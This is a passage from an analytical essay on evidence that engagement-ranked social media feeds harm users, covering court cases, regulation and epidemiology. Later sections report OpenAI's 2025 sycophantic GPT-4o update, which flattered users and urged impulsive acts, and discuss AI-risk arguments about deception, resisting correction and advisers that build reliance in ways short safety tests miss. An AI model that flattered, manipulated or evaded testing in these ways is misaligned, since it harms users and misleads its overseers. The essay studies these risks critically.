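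The mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, had told reporters in March 2018 that social media played a "determining role" in Myanmar. The mission was more careful in its written report. There it called for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and regretted that the company could not supply figures on hate speech in the country. So the best-known official finding against Facebook concerns what people posted and how slowly the company removed it. Facebook accepted in November 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

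Amnesty International made the case against ranking in a 2022 report that drew on the documents Haugen had copied. In one of them, Meta staff discussed a video featuring U Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk whom Facebook had already banned. More than 70 percent of the video's views came from Facebook suggesting it to people who were watching something else. That is good evidence that the recommender spread hateful material to people who hadn't searched for it, but it doesn't show how the video affected them. The army also didn't depend on recommendations alone. Its officers ran popular Facebook pages under false identities, and a chronological feed would have shown their posts to followers too.

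### The death of Molly Russell

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from north-west London, died in November 2017. At her inquest in September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content".

A coroner in England establishes how a person died and may not decide who is liable. The coroner works on the balance of probabilities, and a factor counts as a cause if it contributed more than minimally to the death. Walker found that the online material had done so, which is a weaker finding than that she would have lived without it.

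In her last six months, Molly saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram. About 2,100 of them (13 percent) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Walker found that the platforms' algorithms had sometimes produced binges of images, videos and text, including material she hadn't asked for. Pinterest had also emailed her suggestions of posts about depression, and one of its executives told the inquest that the site had not been safe when she used it. Meta's witness apologized for some posts that broke Instagram's rules but defended many others as acceptable.

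This finding comes much closer than the UN's to blaming a recommender, though moderation and ranking both contributed to what Molly saw. If Instagram had removed the posts, its algorithm could not have sent them to her. A chronological feed without those removals would still have shown her any such posts from accounts she followed.

### Why American lawyers attacked design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects American websites from liability for what their users post, so a lawsuit claiming that other people's photographs on Instagram made a girl ill would probably fail before reaching a jury. Lawyers for young users therefore argued that the apps themselves were badly designed. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), they criticized features such as infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay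 and beauty filters, and called the result a "digital casino".

Ranking is harder to classify because the company writes the formula, but the formula only selects other people's posts. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a mother sue TikTok over videos of a dangerous challenge that its For You feed had shown her ten-year-old daughter. The judges reasoned that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 didn't cover them. But if recommendations are a platform's own speech, the First Amendment may protect them. The Supreme Court indicated the same year, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, that this protection extends to platforms that choose posts according to their own content standards. It did not decide whether the protection also covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, which is roughly how pure engagement-based ranking works.

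The focus on design got the cases to trial, but it makes the verdicts less informative about ranking, because a company could switch every user to a chronological feed and still keep the infinite scroll, notifications and filters.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in Los Angeles, known as Kaley or K.G.M., was 20 at the time of the trial. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and testified that as a child she spent up to 16 hours a day on social media. She described going to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had, comparing herself with others, and altering her face with filters. She developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. Much of this testimony is about features other than the ranking, such as like counts and filters.

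Jurors had to decide whether each company had been negligent, whether its negligence was a substantial factor in Kaley's harm, and whether it had failed to warn of dangers it knew about. They found against both companies on 25 March 2026. ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) reports a vote of 10 to 2, which is enough for a verdict in a California civil case. The jurors awarded $3 million in compensation and, after finding malice, oppression or fraud, another $3 million as punishment. Meta's share of the total was 70 percent, or $4.2 million.

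The companies had blamed Kaley's problems on other things. Meta pointed to medical records of emotional and physical abuse at home, and both companies stressed that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. YouTube's lawyers compared the platform to television and noted that she used it less as she got older, as Desmarais (2026) reports in *Meta and YouTube made addictive products that harmed young people*. Zuckerberg asked the jury why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. Research on self-control and on the fear of being left out suggests two possible reasons but doesn't show whether either applied to Kaley.

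The documents shown at trial, which included plans to attract children below Instagram's minimum age, were also evidence about the companies' conduct. One juror said afterwards that the jury had wanted the companies "to feel it". That is a legitimate purpose of punitive damages, but half of the $6 million was therefore a judgment on how the companies behaved, and the size of the award is weak evidence of how ill they made the plaintiff.

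In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). By mid-July both companies had appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had warned in March that the companies had some strong grounds for appeal and that higher courts might reduce or overturn the verdicts.

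### What "substantial factor" means

California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. Conduct generally doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it.

The companies could therefore have been right about much of Kaley's history and still lost. If abuse at home makes a girl depressed, and she then withdraws from her friends into Instagram and gets worse, a jury can hold Instagram partly responsible for her getting worse without deciding that it caused the depression. Michigan Public reports that jurors did not have to decide whether the companies had created Kaley's problems. The 70–30 split doesn't show how much the companies contributed to her getting worse, because it divides the blame only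 between Meta and YouTube.

### Did the jury outrun the science?

Throughout the trial the companies maintained that there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness. Critics of the verdict can add that social media addiction has no agreed definition, and can cite the National Academies' sceptical report. On this view, twelve jurors with no scientific training decided in a few weeks a question that specialists had been unable to resolve in a decade.

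The reply is that the jury decided whether social media harmed one woman, which is a different question from whether it harms the average teenager. The small average benefit of leaving Facebook in the 2020 trial, for instance, could have come entirely from 3 percent of users improving by two standard deviations. A jury could find that Kaley belongs to such a minority without contradicting the trial.

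It still needs a reason to put her there. Lawyers in cases about drugs and chemicals face the same problem, and divide it into general causation (can this exposure cause the illness?) and specific causation (did it do so in this person?). A common way to get from one to the other starts with the relative risk, RR, which is the rate of illness among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable people who weren't exposed. If exposure explains the whole difference, then

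share of exposed cases caused by the exposure = (RR − 1) / RR

The share exceeds one half when RR exceeds 2, and some American courts have required a doubled risk before they accept population statistics as proof in one person's case. For depression among the heaviest-using girls in the Millennium Cohort Study, RR was 2.65. If social media caused all of the extra cases, the share would be 62 percent, enough for "more likely than not". But if half of the extra cases arose because unhappy girls go online more, or because something else caused both the depression and the heavy use, the share drops to 31 percent. Statistics alone would meet the standard only if social media caused at least 80 percent of the extra cases, and psychologists disagree about how many it causes.

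The formula also leaves out people who would have been depressed anyway but whom social media made worse, though they can be counted under California's test. A jury can also look beyond statistics to whether the symptoms followed the heavy use, what the girl did on the apps and what her doctors wrote at the time. In Kaley's case, some of this evidence favoured the companies, such as what her therapist's notes did not mention. Her own account has the same weakness as the answers in Instagram's surveys of teenage girls.

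So the criticism is too strong if it means that no jury could reasonably have found for her. The verdict is fair evidence that social media contributed to one very heavy user's illness, because ten jurors reached that conclusion after hearing weeks of testimony from both sides. But it is poor evidence about ordinary users, since few teenagers spend 16 hours a day on these apps and a case that lawyers take to trial first is unlikely to be typical.

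### New Mexico

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million. State investigators had opened accounts posing as children and documented the sexual solicitations the accounts received and how Meta responded. After a trial of nearly seven weeks, the jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and engaged in "unconscionable" practices that exploited children's inexperience.

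According to CBS News' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law*, jurors worked through a checklist of things that Meta had allegedly failed to disclose, including problems with keeping out children under 13, the amount of content about teenage suicide, and the role of algorithms in prioritizing sensational or harmful posts. Ranking was therefore part of the case, but the offence on this checklist was hiding its effects, and a company could be guilty of that even if the effects were small.

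The $375 million was calculated by counting violations. New Mexico law allows up to $5,000 for each, so at the maximum rate the sum would represent 75,000 violations. Another case in the state shows that a total reached this way can have little to do with any estimate of injury. In October a different judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation, hate speech and other matters, more than 4,000 times what the Los Angeles jury awarded Kaley. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the judge relied on 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years and nearly 44 million violations, at about $570 each. Meta's lawyer argued that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects Meta to appeal.

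Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the second phase of the child-safety case without a jury. It concerned public nuisance, a legal claim that governments have traditionally used against harms to a whole community, such as polluted rivers. On 6 August he ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, most of it for treatment services for young people. He compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to factory pollution, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

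The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) quotes Judge Biedscheid as calling the platforms a "significant contributing factor" in the mental health crisis among the state's young people. This goes further than the Los Angeles verdict, and the criticism about science applies to it much more strongly. His finding is about a population, so nobody can defend it by saying that individuals differ from the average. The trials, surveys and national trends don't establish how much of the rise in adolescent mental illness social media caused, let alone how much one company caused in one state. However, a "significant" contribution might be a small fraction of the total, and a judge may properly rely on internal documents and expert witnesses as well as published research.

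His remedies mostly left the ranking unchanged. Meta must limit New Mexicans under 18 to 90 hours a month, or an average of three hours a day, hide like counts, show warnings and get better at detecting children under 13. He declined to restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations, because competitors use them too and Meta would suffer if it alone had to drop them. The Piñon Post reports that he also thought an order to change the algorithms could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was disappointed because she believes those features play a very important role in problematic use. The order set no deadline for the changes, and Meta said it would appeal.

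### The $17 billion settlement

The states' federal trial against Meta in Oakland ended in its second week without a verdict. On 26 August 2026 the states announced that Meta would pay $17 billion over ten years. Ortutay and Chan report that the agreement settled the claims of 47 states. According to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, the judge approved a deal with 29 states, the number that had joined the federal lawsuit in 2023. Other states had brought their own cases.

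Ruwitch (2026), in *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*, gives the main terms for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours, unless someone changes the default
- no visible counts of likes or reactions on minors' posts
- no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
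- the option of a "non-personalized feed", without an algorithm that targets them

An independent auditor will assess how Meta carries out the changes and whether they work. The auditor will have wide access to Meta's information and the right to speak to the states' attorneys general. A court order also bars Meta from making further deceptive statements about its safety features.

Only the last item on the list, the non-personalized feed, deals with ranking, and teenagers have to opt in to it, which they might not do. During the trial the states accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of publicly promoting a feature called "Take a Break" that very few teenagers used. Teenagers who choose the non-personalized feed will probably differ from those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups won't show what ranking does. The auditor could learn more if Meta offered the feed to randomly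 chosen users first, but the reported terms don't include such an experiment.

Meta will pay about 30 percent of the money, $5.3 billion, only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections, including a one-hour daily limit and a night-time block, and pay a matching amount between them. There is a legitimate reason for this condition, as Biedscheid also recognized. If only Instagram becomes less absorbing, teenagers may move to TikTok, much as adults who left Instagram in the 2020 trial spent the time on other apps. But Meta also saves $5.3 billion if its rivals refuse.

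The settlement is very weak evidence of harm, because Meta denied the allegations and no jury ruled on them. Meta also had financial reasons to settle. It had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that very unlikely, and the yearly payments come to less than 1 percent of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Even a company confident in its science might have paid that to avoid the risk.

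### The cases that never reached a verdict

Later individual cases in Los Angeles have ended without testing the March verdict. A 15-year-old from Florida settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta days before the trial was due to start in July. *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta paid him nothing and that his lawyers mentioned his concern about a gruelling trial. In the next case, brought by two young women aged 18 and 16, all four companies had settled by 2 November on confidential terms. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) reports that experts think the companies dislike their chances with juries. Sarah Gardner, a child safety campaigner, believes that Snap was afraid of what its internal documents would reveal. She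 may be right, but fear of sympathetic plaintiffs would also explain the settlements.

School districts are also suing. One in Kentucky is seeking compensation for classroom disruption, as well as age checks, parental controls and limits on notifications and autoplay. A district's claim rests on what happened to hundreds or thousands of pupils, so its lawyers can't rely on one person's history as Kaley's did. Such a trial could subject the population evidence to cross-examination. In August 2026 the companies still faced thousands of lawsuits from districts, states and individuals, according to Reuters' *What's the latest in the trials* (2026).

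### European action against the feed itself

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks to mental health, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission, which enforces the act, can fine a company up to 6 percent of its global annual revenue without having to prove that its platform made any particular person ill.

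In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design broke the law, partly because infinite scroll could put users into what it called "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July it made a similar accusation against Facebook and Instagram (ABC News, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle design features it calls addictive*, 2026).

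The Commission's third set of findings against TikTok that year, on 6 November, concerned the ranking. It said that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the For You feed shows, and that this can damage mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told journalists that the case was the first in which EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). They used "rabbit hole" to mean repeated exposure to the same kind of video, whereas researchers studying YouTube looked for a drift toward extreme content.

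The investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. Their selection separates the effects of ranking from those of moderation better than the Myanmar case or the Molly Russell inquest did, because better enforcement of TikTok's existing rules would not have removed any of the videos. They also concluded that TikTok's remedies don't work. For instance, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

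The Commission has published less about how it established the separate claim that the repetition makes people ill. It is keeping its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which is understandable but prevents outside researchers from checking the results. TikTok can see and challenge the evidence. According to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, the company called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and pointed to the control it gives users over what they see.

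The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users say they want. This would be a large test of ranking by stated rather than revealed preferences, although ranking by users' own ratings did little to remove attacks on political opponents in Milli and colleagues' audit. A proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, would go further and forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children.

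TikTok may already hold better evidence than any regulator has published. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, into the death of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who took his own life in February 2022 after the app had shown him many videos about sadness and suicide. His account was in a control group of about 10 percent of users, who did not receive changes meant to reduce repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One death can't show what those changes would have done. But if TikTok chose the group at random, comparing rates of self-harm and depression between teenagers in the group and other teenage users would directly test the effect of the ranking, in the age group that most of the published experiments left out.

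## Why no single failure event appeared, and what AI-risk writers infer from that

Engagement-ranked feeds have run for well over a decade without an accident like Knight Capital's, which investigators traced to one server on one morning. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) take this as a warning that a system can harm people for years without causing an accident that would make anyone stop it. Feeds support that warning only if they have harmed people, which is disputed.

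### When almost everyone is exposed

Long before social media, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described one of the obstacles in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). Researchers usually look for the cause of a disease by comparing people who have had some exposure with people who haven't. Rose pointed out that this fails if everyone has had the same exposure, because the comparison then shows only what makes some people more susceptible than others. Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, imagines a population in which everyone has smoked the same amount. Smoking would explain none of the difference between the people who got lung cancer and those who didn't, so researchers would need a second population that smoked less to identify the cause.

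Even where exposure varies, a strong cause can explain little of the variation between individuals. In a study of British civil servants that Marmot cites, age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7 percent of the variation in lung cancer deaths, because most smokers don't die of it. Yet 95 percent of the deaths were among smokers. Similarly, Orben and Przybylski found that digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in adolescents' well-being, but that figure alone doesn't show that technology is harmless. The comparison with smoking is limited, though, because many teenagers who hardly use social media are depressed.

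People spend different amounts of time on feeds, and some have no account, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues put the number of social media users at nearly 5 billion and consider it essentially impossible to find non-users who represent a whole population. If feeds harm people through their classmates, newspapers or politicians, the harm reaches non-users too, and no group within a country is unexposed. Researchers then have to compare countries or decades, which also differ in their schools, political parties, television and much else.

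### A small shift in a large population

Suppose, purely for illustration, that ranked feeds worsen teenagers' depression scores by 0.05 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve and 10 percent of teenagers were above the cutoff for depression before the shift, about 10.9 percent would be above it afterwards. Among 10 million teenagers, that is about 90,000 extra cases.

Nobody could tell which teenagers make up the 90,000 extra cases. If the questionnaire has a standard deviation of 5 points, each teenager's score has risen by a quarter of a point, too little to detect in one person's answers. Of the about 1.09 million teenagers now above the cutoff, only one in 12 would otherwise have been below it. The relative risk is 1.09, far short of the doubling that some American courts have required, so none of the 90,000 could win a case on statistics alone.

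A trial could detect the shift. For an 80 percent chance of doing so at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, each of its two groups would need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300 people

That is enough to compare average scores, but comparing the shares above the cutoff would take about 18,000 people per group. If participants' friends stayed on the ranked feed and this preserved half the harm, the measurable effect would be halved. Halving an effect quadruples the number of people needed, so even comparing averages would then take about 25,000 per group. The 2020 trials with Meta were large enough to detect a shift of 0.05 s.d. in average scores, but all their participants were adults.

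The shift is harder to see if it happens slowly. If it built up evenly over ten years, the share of depressed teenagers would rise by 0.09 percentage points a year. A yearly survey of 10,000 teenagers has a margin of error of about 0.6 points in either direction, so even a comparison of the first and last surveys would only just reveal the change.

The actual rise in depression among American girls, from 12 to 23 percent, was easy to detect in surveys but is hard to attribute to a cause. A shift of 0.05 s.d. would account for about a ninth of it. The rest would need other causes, any of which could also explain that ninth.

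### Who could have noticed

Spillovers can bias even a company's own experiments. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes tests on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou of changes meant to make users share more. When the company randomly assigned individual users, those with the new version influenced people in the comparison group by sharing with them, so the estimated effect was too low. The remedy was to group users who interact into clusters and assign each whole cluster to one version.

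A platform can therefore measure some spillovers when it wants to increase sharing, and it could use the same method to measure loneliness or hostility. But comparing clusters of friends wouldn't detect a change in how politicians write for an entire country. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also point out that people's reactions to one another can weaken or reverse an effect as well as enlarge it.

Users have trouble noticing how a feed changes them because their own choices shape what they see. A girl whose feed shows little except diet videos has probably watched many of them, so she, her parents and the company can all plausibly say that she chose them. Her choices at any one moment can't show how much of her interest in dieting she brought to the app and how much she developed there.

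Outside researchers lack the data. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) calls the large platforms "walled gardens", where outsiders depend on case-by-case collaboration and often don't know what experiments the company itself is running. Amy Orben and Nathan Matias, a researcher at Cornell University, see a further delay because people often demand proof that a technology causes harm before they let anyone test a remedy, although testing remedies is one way to find out. According to the University of Cambridge, they propose a lower threshold, "minimum viable evidence", which would fall further if a company obstructed research. This would waste some effort on products that turn out to be harmless.

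Executives could see the most, but they followed measures of business success most closely, and ranking generally improved those. When one got worse, they acted quickly, as Facebook did after comments fell in 2017. An engineer looking for a malfunction would have found none, and Lerman argues that better predictions could even worsen the mismatch between the feed and people's interests.

### A harmless feed would look the same

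These obstacles explain how harm could have escaped notice, but they aren't evidence of harm, since a harmless feed would also have produced no failure event.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that feeds do slow, widespread harm and that they do none. She also thinks that slow harm would have had a 2 percent chance of causing a datable accident by now, and that a harmless feed would have had no chance. Learning that no accident has happened should lower her estimate of the probability of harm from 50 percent to 49.5 percent. The lack of an accident is almost no evidence about whether feeds do slow harm, so critics and defenders of the platforms should both stop using it as an argument.

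The same obstacles would hide benefits. If feeds had slowly made isolated people less lonely, no single event would have shown it.

### The leak, the verdicts and the time it took to act

The alleged harms built up over years, although the 2021 leak of Facebook's documents and the 2026 verdicts look like single failure events because they have specific dates. The date of the leak is when the public learned about the company's research. The Los Angeles verdict comes closer to a failure event, but Kaley's illness had no clear starting point and the jurors made no separate finding about ranking. Molly Russell died on a known date, but the coroner's finding about algorithms came almost five years later.

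Where companies did act on a problem, they usually took years:

| Problem | Early internal warning | Change | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook's boost for posts likely to spread through reshares | Memo, autumn 2018 | Reduced for civic and health posts, spring 2020 | About 1.5 years |
| Facebook's recommendations of extremist groups | Presentation, 2016 | By February 2020, a stated policy of trying not to recommend polarizing groups | About 4 years |
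| Instagram and girls' body image | Slide, 2019 | Version for teenagers, September 2024 | About 5 years |

The delays show how slowly the companies responded, but not how long any harm lasted. The changes don't prove that the problems were serious. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects to critics who treat every change by a technology company as proof that they were right, because companies may also change a harmless product if enough people complain.

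### A chatbot's flattery, reversed in days

In April 2025 the AI company OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. The update went wrong in a similar way, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model became noticeably more sycophantic, not only flattering people but also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

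OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several weighted measures, much as a feed weights predicted likes and replies. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the new version did well in automated tests, and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway.

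The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear to OpenAI. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

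Up to the launch, this closely resembles what happened at Facebook. The company gave weight to a reaction that was easy to record, and it put good numbers ahead of its own staff's doubts.

The problem was much easier to notice afterwards, because the change came all at once. Users could compare Friday's chatbot with Wednesday's and show each other examples of its flattery, whereas someone scrolling through a feed sees only her own and has no earlier version to compare it with. OpenAI had also published a standard for its models' behaviour. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the standard had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. Restoring the old model also undid most of the change. Facebook could restore an old ranking weight, but publishers and political parties would keep the habits they had formed under the new one.

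OpenAI reversed the update because the model was behaving in a way it was not supposed to, even though nobody had shown that a few days of flattery made anyone ill. If the company had first demanded a randomized trial showing damage to users' mental health, the update could have stayed in place for years.

The episode is only partly reassuring, because the change OpenAI caught was sudden. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while without testing releases for it. If the same change had arrived in five small steps, users might not have noticed any of them.

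### Feeds as a warning about AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, helped make feeds a standard example in writing on AI risk with his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that an algorithm trained to maximize clicks learns to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he says, so the algorithm makes users more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

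In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell told the US Senate that feeds are an early example of "the King Midas problem", in which a machine pursues an objective that its designers specified wrongly. The name refers to the king who was granted his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. "These are very simple algorithms, of course," Russell added. He fears that a more intelligent system with the wrong objective would also deceive people and stop them from interfering.

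Russell's account of feeds is more confident than the evidence allows. Simulated recommenders have learned to shift users' tastes to increase engagement, but nobody has shown a commercial feed doing it. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, wrote in 2022 that the extent of such influence in practice had yet to be measured. The next year, Russell told senators that recommenders "learn to manipulate humans and polarize societies". Stray, who works at the Berkeley research centre that Russell founded, has been more careful. In *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (2023), he, Thorburn and Bengani describe the evidence for filter bubbles, echo chambers and rabbit holes as mixed.

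In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) rely much less on feeds. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over those roles, people could gradually lose their influence without any machine rebelling. They treat feeds as an early sign of what could happen to culture, writing that "recommendation algorithms have already optimized content to be increasingly addictive", and they expect AI to find and exploit people's psychological weaknesses more efficiently. They add that society has only "slowly and painfully" become aware of dangers such as social media algorithms, and that faster technology would leave less time to learn.

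They give no measurement for "increasingly addictive". The closest evidence is the phone experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, which estimated that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use, but it measured one period and can't show a rise. Little of the AI-risk writers' argument depends on the claim, however. A feed still needs people to look at it, so it can't show what would happen to a culture that no longer needed an audience.

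Other work treats slow loss of control as a separate category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as a build-up of smaller disruptions, with no single agent to blame, that weakens society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Feeds could at most illustrate the build-up, since no such catastrophe has followed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Feeds have faced many interruptions, including lawsuits, leaks and a national age limit, though few have changed the ranking itself.

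Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, warn that a system that does exactly what people intend could still take control away from them by changing what they intend, while leaving them with "a false sense that humans are still the loci of causality". They are mainly concerned with superhuman AI, and they discuss polarizing recommenders as related work. In their simulations, an AI drastically changed simulated people's values even when its influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. If real people worked that way, a feed could change them without anyone noticing, but that is an assumption of the simulations, not a finding about people.

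### Can people just switch it off?

Unlike the machines Russell fears, a feed can't stop anyone from closing the app. Shah adds that advanced AI is hard to make safe mainly because it would act deliberately and make plans in new situations. He thinks recommenders don't do that, so he expects work on them to teach little about AI safety. Some recommenders trained by reinforcement learning do plan ahead in a limited way, but even those don't resist being turned off. Feeds can therefore illustrate a badly chosen objective, but not an AI that resists correction.

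Being free to leave has protected people less than it might seem, though. A student can delete TikTok from her own phone but not from her classmates' phones, and Bursztyn and colleagues measured this trap. Among all students, including non-users, 57 percent preferred a world without TikTok and 58 percent a world without Instagram, according to *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a newsletter article about the study.

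Habit can also weaken a person's freedom to leave. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who takes advice from an AI that can do nothing except talk. The share of her behaviour that follows the advice, ε, changes with each exchange:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how much a message builds her reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. With the invented values η = 0.01 and δ = 0.002, if she starts by following the advice 10 percent of the time, she follows it just under 11 percent of the time after one exchange and about 61 percent after a hundred, though she was free to ignore every message. Oberman argues that what a person wants can also drift over a relationship, and writes that neither this drift nor the change in reliance is felt as a loss.

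In his worked example, an adviser that maximizes approval has no reason to build reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but has one in sessions of 16. A safety test that used the shorter sessions would find nothing wrong. This is a mathematical result about advice, with no data on feeds. The phone experiment did find that social media use builds a habit.

### The managers knew

Like Midas with his wish, Facebook's executives may not have known at first what their new formula would do. But by the end of 2018 their own data scientists had told them it had unhealthy side effects, and they kept most of it. They never lost control of the software and could change its weights when they chose to, so the case is a poor precedent for machines escaping their makers.

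The case of social media feeds fits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues better. They claim, citing Russell, that where society already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. A company that declines to fix its ranking because engagement might fall is responding to such a reward. But cigarette companies responded to the same ordinary commercial reward without machine learning, so the case is at least as much about how firms behave as about AI.

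The larger difficulty is that the harm is unproven. If feeds did little damage, they aren't an example of great damage going unnoticed. Some of the people who raised the alarm have partly accepted this. Vendrov and Nixon wrote an essay calling for more effort to make recommenders serve their users, and it listed addiction and political radicalization among the side effects. In 2021, after Shah challenged them, they added a note that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", though they maintained that their main argument didn't depend on it. Experiments since then have found that some hostile posts make people dislike their opponents more and that X's algorithm shifted some users' opinions, but those effects are far smaller than a resurgence of fascism.

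A more modest inference, which doesn't depend on how harmful feeds are, is that a society can adopt an optimizing system almost universally before it has any good way to check what the system is doing to people. Facebook reintroduced ranking in 2009, billions of people now use ranked feeds, and researchers still disagree about whether the harm is large or close to nothing. A few years without an accident would therefore be weak evidence that the next such system is safe, though none of this shows that it is likely to be harmful.

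Russell wants developers to show that their systems are safe before releasing them. Tests before release work best for failures that show up quickly, and even OpenAI's update passed most of its tests. A company could also keep a random set of users off a new system from the first day, which would preserve the comparison that feed researchers now lack. Twitter did this when it introduced ranking, but it chose the users individually, so any effect that spread from person to person would have reached them too.
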